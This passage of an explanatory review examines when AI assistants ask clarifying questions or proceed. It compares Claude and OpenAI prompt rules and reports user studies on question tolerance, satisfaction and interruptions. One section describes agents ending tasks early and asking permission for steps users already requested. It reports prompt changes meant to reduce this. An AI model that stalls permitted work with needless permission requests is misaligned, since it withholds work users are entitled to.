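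Anthropic gave much more specific guidance in the system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The "acting_vs_clarifying" passage in the version of 16 April 2026 (Anthropic, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7*, 2026) states that when minor details are missing, people usually want a reasonable attempt now, "not to be interviewed first". Claude should ask up front only if it can't answer without the missing information, for example when the user mentions an attachment that isn't there. If a tool such as a search or a calendar might supply that information, Claude should use it before asking.

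Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, compared the two models' prompts and found that the passage was new. By 30 October, Anthropic had removed it from the Opus 4.7 prompt but kept a shorter rule, already there in April, that Claude should ask no more than one question per response and try to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification. The same rule appears in the 9 November prompts for two other models (Anthropic, *Claude Opus 4.8 system prompts*, 2026; Anthropic, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

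The later Opus 4.7 prompts also keep a rule about looking things up. If someone asks "did my team win last night", Claude should search for a tool that can identify the team before asking which one they mean. Anthropic may therefore have removed the April passage just to shorten the prompt, and the removal doesn't mean that it now wants more questions. A new model with better habits can't explain the removal, because both versions of the prompt are for Opus 4.7.

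The table compares the main rules.

| Document | When to proceed | When to ask |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | A typical person's preferences are a safe guide | A costly action may rest on a mistaken, conflicting or planted instruction |
| Claude's constitution | The agent task is simple | The next action could be destructive |
| Claude Opus 4.7 prompt, April 2026 | Only minor details are missing, or a tool could supply them | The request is unanswerable without the missing information |
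| Claude Opus 4.7 prompt, November 2026 | The query is ambiguous but Claude can attempt it | After an attempt, with at most one question per response |
| Anthropic's sample prompt for Fable 5.1 agents | The step is reversible and follows from the request | The action is destructive or changes the scope of the task |

The chat prompts favor guessing the most, which makes sense because the user can correct a written answer with another message. The medicine instruction in these prompts is an exception. It requires Claude to ask for the child's age and weight before giving a dose, because a parent might act on a wrong answer before anyone corrects it.

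Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.1 recommends that an agent with a question partway through a task first do everything that doesn't depend on the answer. The agent should then state an assumption and continue, unless a wrong guess would be unsafe or make the work useless. In that case, it should deliver the finished part and put the question at the end of the same message.

Developers can change how readily Claude acts on an unclear request. *Prompting best practices* provides one instruction that makes Claude act on its best reading of the request, and an opposite one that limits it to research and recommendations until the user clearly asks for changes. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompts for its website and mobile apps don't apply to products that other companies build on its models, so the same model may ask more or less in another product.

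### Users who want to be interviewed first

Some people who use coding agents object to the April passage because they want the agent to question them before it starts. One programmer said they require this interview for every project. The agent saves the answers in a file that takes precedence over its plan, because the programmer's intentions otherwise get lost in a long conversation. Another heavy user welcomed the change because they had found that earlier versions of Claude asked three questions before doing anything.

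Their preferences may differ because their work does. A wrong first attempt at a short script wastes a minute, and seeing it may help the user work out what they want. A wrong assumption about the design of a large program can affect weeks of work. The programmer's file also lets each answer be reused, which makes asking less of a burden.

For some projects, Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* suggests telling the model to interview the user about anything ambiguous, one question at a time, starting with questions whose answers would change the program's architecture. This is consistent with the April passage, which describes what people typically want when they haven't said. A user who requests an interview has chosen to make those decisions, so the questions shift responsibility only if they concern matters the user can't judge.

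### Do the rules change behaviour?

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.1, which recommends two additions to the prompt to stop the model from ending its work early or asking permission for steps the user has already requested. The first tells the model that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions during the task, so it should take reversible steps without asking and stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope. Anthropic reports that the two additions reduce the problem, that the first has most of the effect, and that its opening sentence about the absent user is especially important.

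Anthropic also warns that the first addition can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. The instruction therefore seems to reduce useful questions as well as needless ones, as it would if it made the model less ready to ask in general. Anthropic gives no figures for either effect and advises checking the trade-off on one's own tasks.

The sentence about the absent user may also be false. If a developer adds it to a product where people do watch the agent work, the agent will interrupt them less but may guess about things a person could have settled in seconds. Anthropic suggests following that sentence with a list of any confirmations the product does need.

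The prompt comparisons by Sturgeon and colleagues and by Dutta and colleagues, described earlier, also show that instructions can change how models ask questions. Neither study measured whether the extra questions passed decisions to the user that the assistant should have made.

OpenAI reports that its newer models comply with the Model Spec better than older ones across a broad set of test scenarios. Some of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules written after their release, though OpenAI considers that share small. OpenAI groups the results by section of the Model Spec, so they don't give a rate of needless questions or permission requests. It also describes the document as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do.

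Reports that Claude asked fewer questions after April can't show what the new passage did, because Opus 4.7 and its prompt arrived on the same day. Running Opus 4.7 on the same requests with and without the passage would isolate the passage's effect. The test would need clear requests, ambiguous ones and some that call for an irreversible action, since a rule that prevents needless questions about a chart could also prevent a necessary question about deleting the chart's data.

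## How many questions will users put up with?

People will answer ten or more quick questions in a row when they can see that their answers are helping. They are far less patient with irrelevant questions. The best-known counts predate chat assistants and come from paid participants, so they are probably too high for an ordinary request.

### Answering questions to find a product

In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) had paid workers in the United States find an Amazon product by answering questions. Each worker read the product's title and description, which then disappeared from the screen. The system asked whether particular terms were relevant to the product, and the worker answered yes, no or not sure. After each answer, the system showed pictures of the sixteen products it ranked as most likely. Workers could stop whenever they liked.

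The system replaced one group's wrong answers with correct ones before choosing its next question, and used the other group's answers as given.

| | Wrong answers corrected | Answers used as given |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53 | 48 |
| Average questions answered per product | 11.4 | 21 |
| Median questions answered per product | 7 | 14 |
| Median time per answer | 5.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
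| Answers that contradicted the product description | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| Stopped because they had found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

The group whose answers the system used as given is the more realistic one. These workers' mistakes gave the system wrong information, so it took longer to reach the right product. That, rather than greater patience, is probably why they answered almost twice as many questions. More than half of them said they stopped because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant, so their average of 21 questions is closer to the point where people give up than to a number they are happy with. When the other group was asked afterwards how many questions they would be willing to answer, about half chose 6 to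 10.

The time involved was also short. Fourteen answers at about four seconds each take roughly a minute.

Workers made mistakes at about the same rate throughout a conversation, so tiredness made them stop rather than answer carelessly. Error rates varied much more between questions than between workers, and workers got a few questions wrong almost every time. Zou and colleagues suggest that these questions were themselves ambiguous. A system gains little from asking such a question, because a wrong reply reduces a question's value, as the earlier worked example showed.

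### Why ordinary users are probably less patient

Several features of this experiment encouraged people to keep going. Zou and colleagues paid each worker $2.50, hired only people with a strong record on the platform, and excluded those who seemed to answer at random. The workers also knew exactly what they were looking for, and the pictures let them see whether they were getting closer.

Someone who asks an assistant for a chart usually has no finished chart in mind to check each question against. The questions may also take more thought. "Who is the audience for these slides?" can't be answered with a yes or no, and if it takes 30 seconds to answer, that is as long as about seven of the product questions. Many people also use an assistant to save time, while the workers' whole job was to answer questions.

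The experiment may understate users' patience, because the workers had no use for the product and a person with more at stake might answer more questions. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, studied people asking a chatbot about their own health, such as the cause of a rash or of daily headaches. Ten of them tried one version that answered immediately and another instructed to ask four to ten questions first. Participants valued the questions even when they had to wait several turns for an answer. But these were hour-long interviews with a researcher, so participants had less reason to give up than someone using a chatbot alone.

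In a larger test, 130 people each discussed a health question of their own with ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash and with a version that Google had trained to ask for relevant details. They used the two in random order without knowing which was which. They preferred the version that asked for details, including for how efficiently it answered their question. However, that version also showed its best answer so far in a panel beside its questions, so people could see something useful before they finished answering. This layout may explain the preference as much as the questions do. Participants were also told to spend at least three minutes on each conversation, so the test could not measure how soon they would have left.

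### One bad question can outweigh several good ones

The number of questions matters less if people find some useful and others annoying. In *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) found that good questions in web search improved people's search results and satisfaction, while poor and middling ones did harm. People's willingness to engage with a question also depended on how hard they found the task and how good the search results already were.

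*Asking Clarifying Questions*, by Zou, Sun and colleagues, reports a related experiment with several questions in a row. Its 89 participants researched topics such as a trip to Bellevue, Washington, using a search engine that could display a question above the results. A good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with Bellevue, Washington, among the options. A middling one was whether they needed information about Bellevue, Nebraska, and a poor one was what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

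People could ignore the question and type a new search. They clicked an answer to about a quarter of the poor questions and nearly two-thirds of the others. The table compares the ratings they gave at the end of a search session.

| Questions during the session | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Rated helpful | Rated unhelpful | Relevant pages found per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% | 50% | 1.7 |
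| Poor ones only | 3.00 | 22% | 70% | 1.9 |
| Middling ones only | 3.63 | 50% | 33% | 1.7 |
| Good ones only | 3.65 | 72% | 12% | 2.0 |
| One with every search, including a good one | 3.32 | 62% | 28% | 1.4 |

People who saw only poor questions found relevant pages about as quickly as everyone else, but they were the least satisfied. This suggests that needless questions can annoy people even when they are free to ignore them. Good questions raised satisfaction, but always showing a question cancelled that gain.

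These differences are only suggestive. Individual ratings typically varied by about a point, and Zou and colleagues report no significance tests for satisfaction. The engine also offered a new question each time someone searched again or answered the last one, so people who struggled saw more questions. A difficult search could explain both the extra questions and the lower rating.

The order of the questions may matter too. Satisfaction averaged 3.28 in sessions where a good question came before a poor one and 3.04 where the poor one came first, so a good question doesn't seem to fully make up for an earlier poor one. But people didn't stop reading the questions altogether after a poor one. They engaged with a later question 61% of the time if it was good and 12% of the time if it was also poor.

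Middling questions did harm in one of the two search studies but scored almost as well as good ones in the other. The Bellevue example may explain why. The question about Nebraska came with the reply "No, Bellevue in Washington", so a person could correct the system's mistake with one click. In a chat, the same question might get only a "no" and need a follow-up.

*Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) draws on more than 74.6 million occasions when Microsoft's search engine Bing showed a clarifying question to ordinary, unpaid users. According to *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of the field, these users were more likely to respond to specific questions. They were also more likely to respond when their search had one subject with several aspects than when it had several possible meanings, even though a wrong guess wastes the most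 effort in the second case. Click rates therefore measure how much people like answering a question, which is an imperfect guide to whether they need it.

Bing users could skip the question and go straight to the results. A chat assistant that waits for a reply before answering doesn't give users that choice, so the same question is likely to be more of a burden there.

### How the form of a question affects patience

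People sometimes find a clarifying question more useful when it gives them more answers to choose from. Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction*, analysed ratings of clarifying questions from Bing, each with two to five clickable answers. In the larger set of ratings, people judged 65% of the questions with two answers to be good, 75% of those with three, and about 85% of those with four or five. With more options, it is more likely that one is what the user wants. A yes-or-no question is quick to answer, but a "no" may lead to another question.

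Questions about a specific detail, such as what the user wanted to know about a subject, generally got better ratings than ones asking the user to restate the request. The evidence for particular wordings is weak, though. "What are you trying to do?" got only good ratings in one dataset and no good ratings in the other.

Users may lose patience faster with spoken questions, since listening to five options takes longer than glancing at them. Results from clickable menus may therefore not carry over to voice assistants. Zou and colleagues cite two studies of spoken clarification, from 2017 and 2018, that support choosing the way of responding to suit the situation.

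M R and colleagues account for differences in the effort of answering by training their image-prompt assistant on free-response, multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. The assistant adapts as simulated users answer or reject its questions. Rejecting a question lets a user object without leaving, which a simple limit on the number of questions doesn't capture.

### A model of users who leave

*Simulating and Modeling the Risk of Conversational Search* (Wang and Ai, 2021) uses two numbers to describe how many questions a user will put up with. Tolerance, τ, is how many bad questions the user accepts before leaving, so a user with a τ of 0 leaves at the first one. Patience, ρ, is how many questions the user will answer in total, however good they are. When a user leaves, the conversation counts as a failure, even if the system could have given the right answer.

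This changes the calculation of whether to ask. A bad question no longer costs just a moment of the user's time, because it may cost the system its chance to answer at all. Suppose a system is right 40% of the time without asking and 50% of the time after a useful reply. If a share r of its questions are relevant, and it can try again after a bad one as long as the user stays, then:

chance of getting a useful reply = 1 − (1 − r)^(τ + 1)

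Asking is worthwhile only if half of that chance is more than 40%, so the chance must be above 80%. With a τ of 0, this means more than 80% of the system's questions must be relevant. The required share falls to 55% with a τ of 1 and to 42% with a τ of 2. A system that asks mediocre questions can therefore drive away an intolerant user even if it would help a tolerant one.

Wang and Ai simulated such users with 3,762 conversations from a Microsoft support forum. The system had to pick the right answer from 100 candidates, and could first ask questions taken from the forum. A question counted as relevant if it came from the same conversation. The table shows how often the user received the right answer with no limit on the total number of questions.

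| Asking policy | τ = 0 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 39.9% | 39.9% | 39.9% |
| Always asks one question first | 37.9% | 43.7% | 46.0% |
| Always asks two questions first | 7.2% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| Learns when to ask | 44.6% | 46.5% | 47.9% |

Always asking one question did slightly worse than never asking if users left at the first bad question, but better if they tolerated one or two bad questions. Every conversation in the set had originally included a clarifying question, so the failures came from asking the wrong question, not from asking when there was nothing to clarify.

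Always asking two questions worked very badly. The original conversations contained only 1.7 clarifying questions on average, so many probably had no second relevant question to ask, but the system had to keep asking until the simulated user left. This is an extreme case of over-clarification, because the fixed number of questions made the system continue after it had learned what it needed.

The policy that learned when to ask did best at every level of tolerance. It looked at the best available question and answer before choosing between them, rather than just judging whether the request was ambiguous. In training, it gained 0.11 for a relevant question and lost 0.89 for an irrelevant one, so the penalty was about eight times the reward, compared with a third of the reward in the HiL-Bench training described earlier.

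The policy also relied on scores for how well each candidate answer and question fitted the conversation. Without these scores, its success rate with the least tolerant users fell from 44.6% to 39.2%, slightly below the rate for never asking. An assistant that can't judge how good its questions are may do better not to ask them when the user is likely to leave.

When users would answer at most two questions in total, a τ of 2 was the only setting where always asking one question beat never asking, with success rates of 48.4% and 46.6%. At a τ of 1, always asking one question had a success rate of 45.2%, lower than the 46.6% for never asking. These figures can't be compared directly with those in the table, because something besides the question limit must have differed between the two sets of runs. The success rate for never asking was 6.7 points higher than in the table, and a limit on questions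 can't affect a system that asks none.

The model is useful for showing how much tolerance matters, but its values of τ are assumptions, not measurements of real people. Wang and Ai also gave every user in a run the same tolerance, whereas real users vary and an assistant doesn't know how tolerant each one is. The bad questions came from unrelated conversations, and a user might react differently to a question that is on topic but redundant, such as one about a date they have just given.

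### Users who feel understood check less

A recent experiment suggests that satisfaction is a poor guide to whether questions have helped. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or booking a trip to New York. Half answered two questions before each recommendation, and the other half received recommendations straight away.

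Zheng and colleagues tried to exclude needless questions. They had GPT-5 write 54 candidates, rated how much each could affect the recommendation, and kept the best 18. Each question offered two options, with an advantage and a drawback for each. Participants rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% agreed that answering them took extra effort.

| | No questions | Two questions |
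|---|---|---|
| Felt the assistant understood their needs (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfied with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Found the recommendation useful (1 to 7) | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Average time spent reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but the small difference in usefulness could be due to chance. They also spent less time reading the recommendations and accepted more of them, including more of the faulty ones.

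Each faulty recommendation broke a requirement that the participant could see on the screen. In the smart lock task, for example, the lock had to be working within a week. The assistant asked whether the participant wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it. If they chose to install it themselves, the faulty recommendation matched that choice but included a bracket that would take two weeks to arrive.

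Participants accepted 60% of the recommendations with this kind of mistake when the assistant had asked about the part of the decision containing the mistake, compared with 43% when it hadn't. They may have felt that installation needed no more thought because they had already decided whether to install the lock themselves.

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. People who answered questions got recommendations based on their answers, while people who answered none got options chosen at random. The share of recommendations that people asked to change because of their preferences fell from 19% to 11%, so the questions saved some corrections. But a better match doesn't explain why people overlooked a broken deadline more often. Questions also made users less careful in the approval fatigue described earlier, but here the questions were useful.

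If people feel better understood just because an assistant asks them a question, needless questions could raise satisfaction without improving the answer. The experiment can't test this because it used a fixed number of questions, all of them useful. Participants also had no personal stake in the decision. Someone spending their own money might check the delivery date more carefully and be less willing to answer questions that didn't matter to them. Zheng and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Jung and colleagues, in which questions increased trust and confidence but also required more mental effort.

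### Interruptions during work

Someone who is busy with another task loses more than the time it takes to answer a question. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), which examines programming assistants that offer help unasked, describes an interruption as having several stages. The programmer stops working, deals with the interruption, and then has to find their place again. The workers in the product experiment had no other task to return to, so the four or five seconds they took per answer don't include this last stage.

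*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) shows how much timing can matter. In May and June 2025, the software company JetBrains added an assistant to the code editor of a group of professional developers, who used it for five days of their normal work. The assistant offered suggestions unprompted at three kinds of moment: when a request to edit code seemed ambiguous, just after the developer rejected an edit, and just after they saved a finished set of changes to the project.

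| When the offer appeared | Offers | Opened | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an ambiguous request | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After a rejected edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |
| After saving finished changes | 155 | 52% | Not given |

Developers opened fewer than half of the assistant's offers that followed an ambiguous request and ignored most of the rest. One developer thought "simplify" was a clear request and was surprised that the assistant needed more to act on, so any question about it would have seemed needless. One participant felt that offers made after a rejected edit were "like advertisement". Developers were most receptive to offers when they had finished a piece of work and were ready to review it.

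These were offers of suggestions that a developer could ignore while carrying on with the task, not questions the assistant needed answered. The numbers are also small, with 16 offers opened after an ambiguous request. A dismissal didn't always mean the offer was unwelcome, since developers said in earlier interviews that they often rejected suggestions because they were moving on to another task.

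Engagement rates stayed fairly steady over the five days, so there was no clear sign of growing fatigue. But the number of computers on which developers were actively using the editor fell from 18 to 8 by the fifth day. If the developers most annoyed by the offers were the ones who stopped, the average for those who remained would not reflect their annoyance.

An agent on a long task must also choose when to interrupt. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* examined how the timing of questions affects the agent's results, but its simulated user supplied the missing details whenever the agent asked. A real person might be busy and answer carelessly, or not at all. If people respond to an agent's questions as the JetBrains developers responded to suggestions, the agent should hold non-urgent questions until the user reaches a natural break. But if a question blocks the rest of the work, waiting to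 ask it delays the result.
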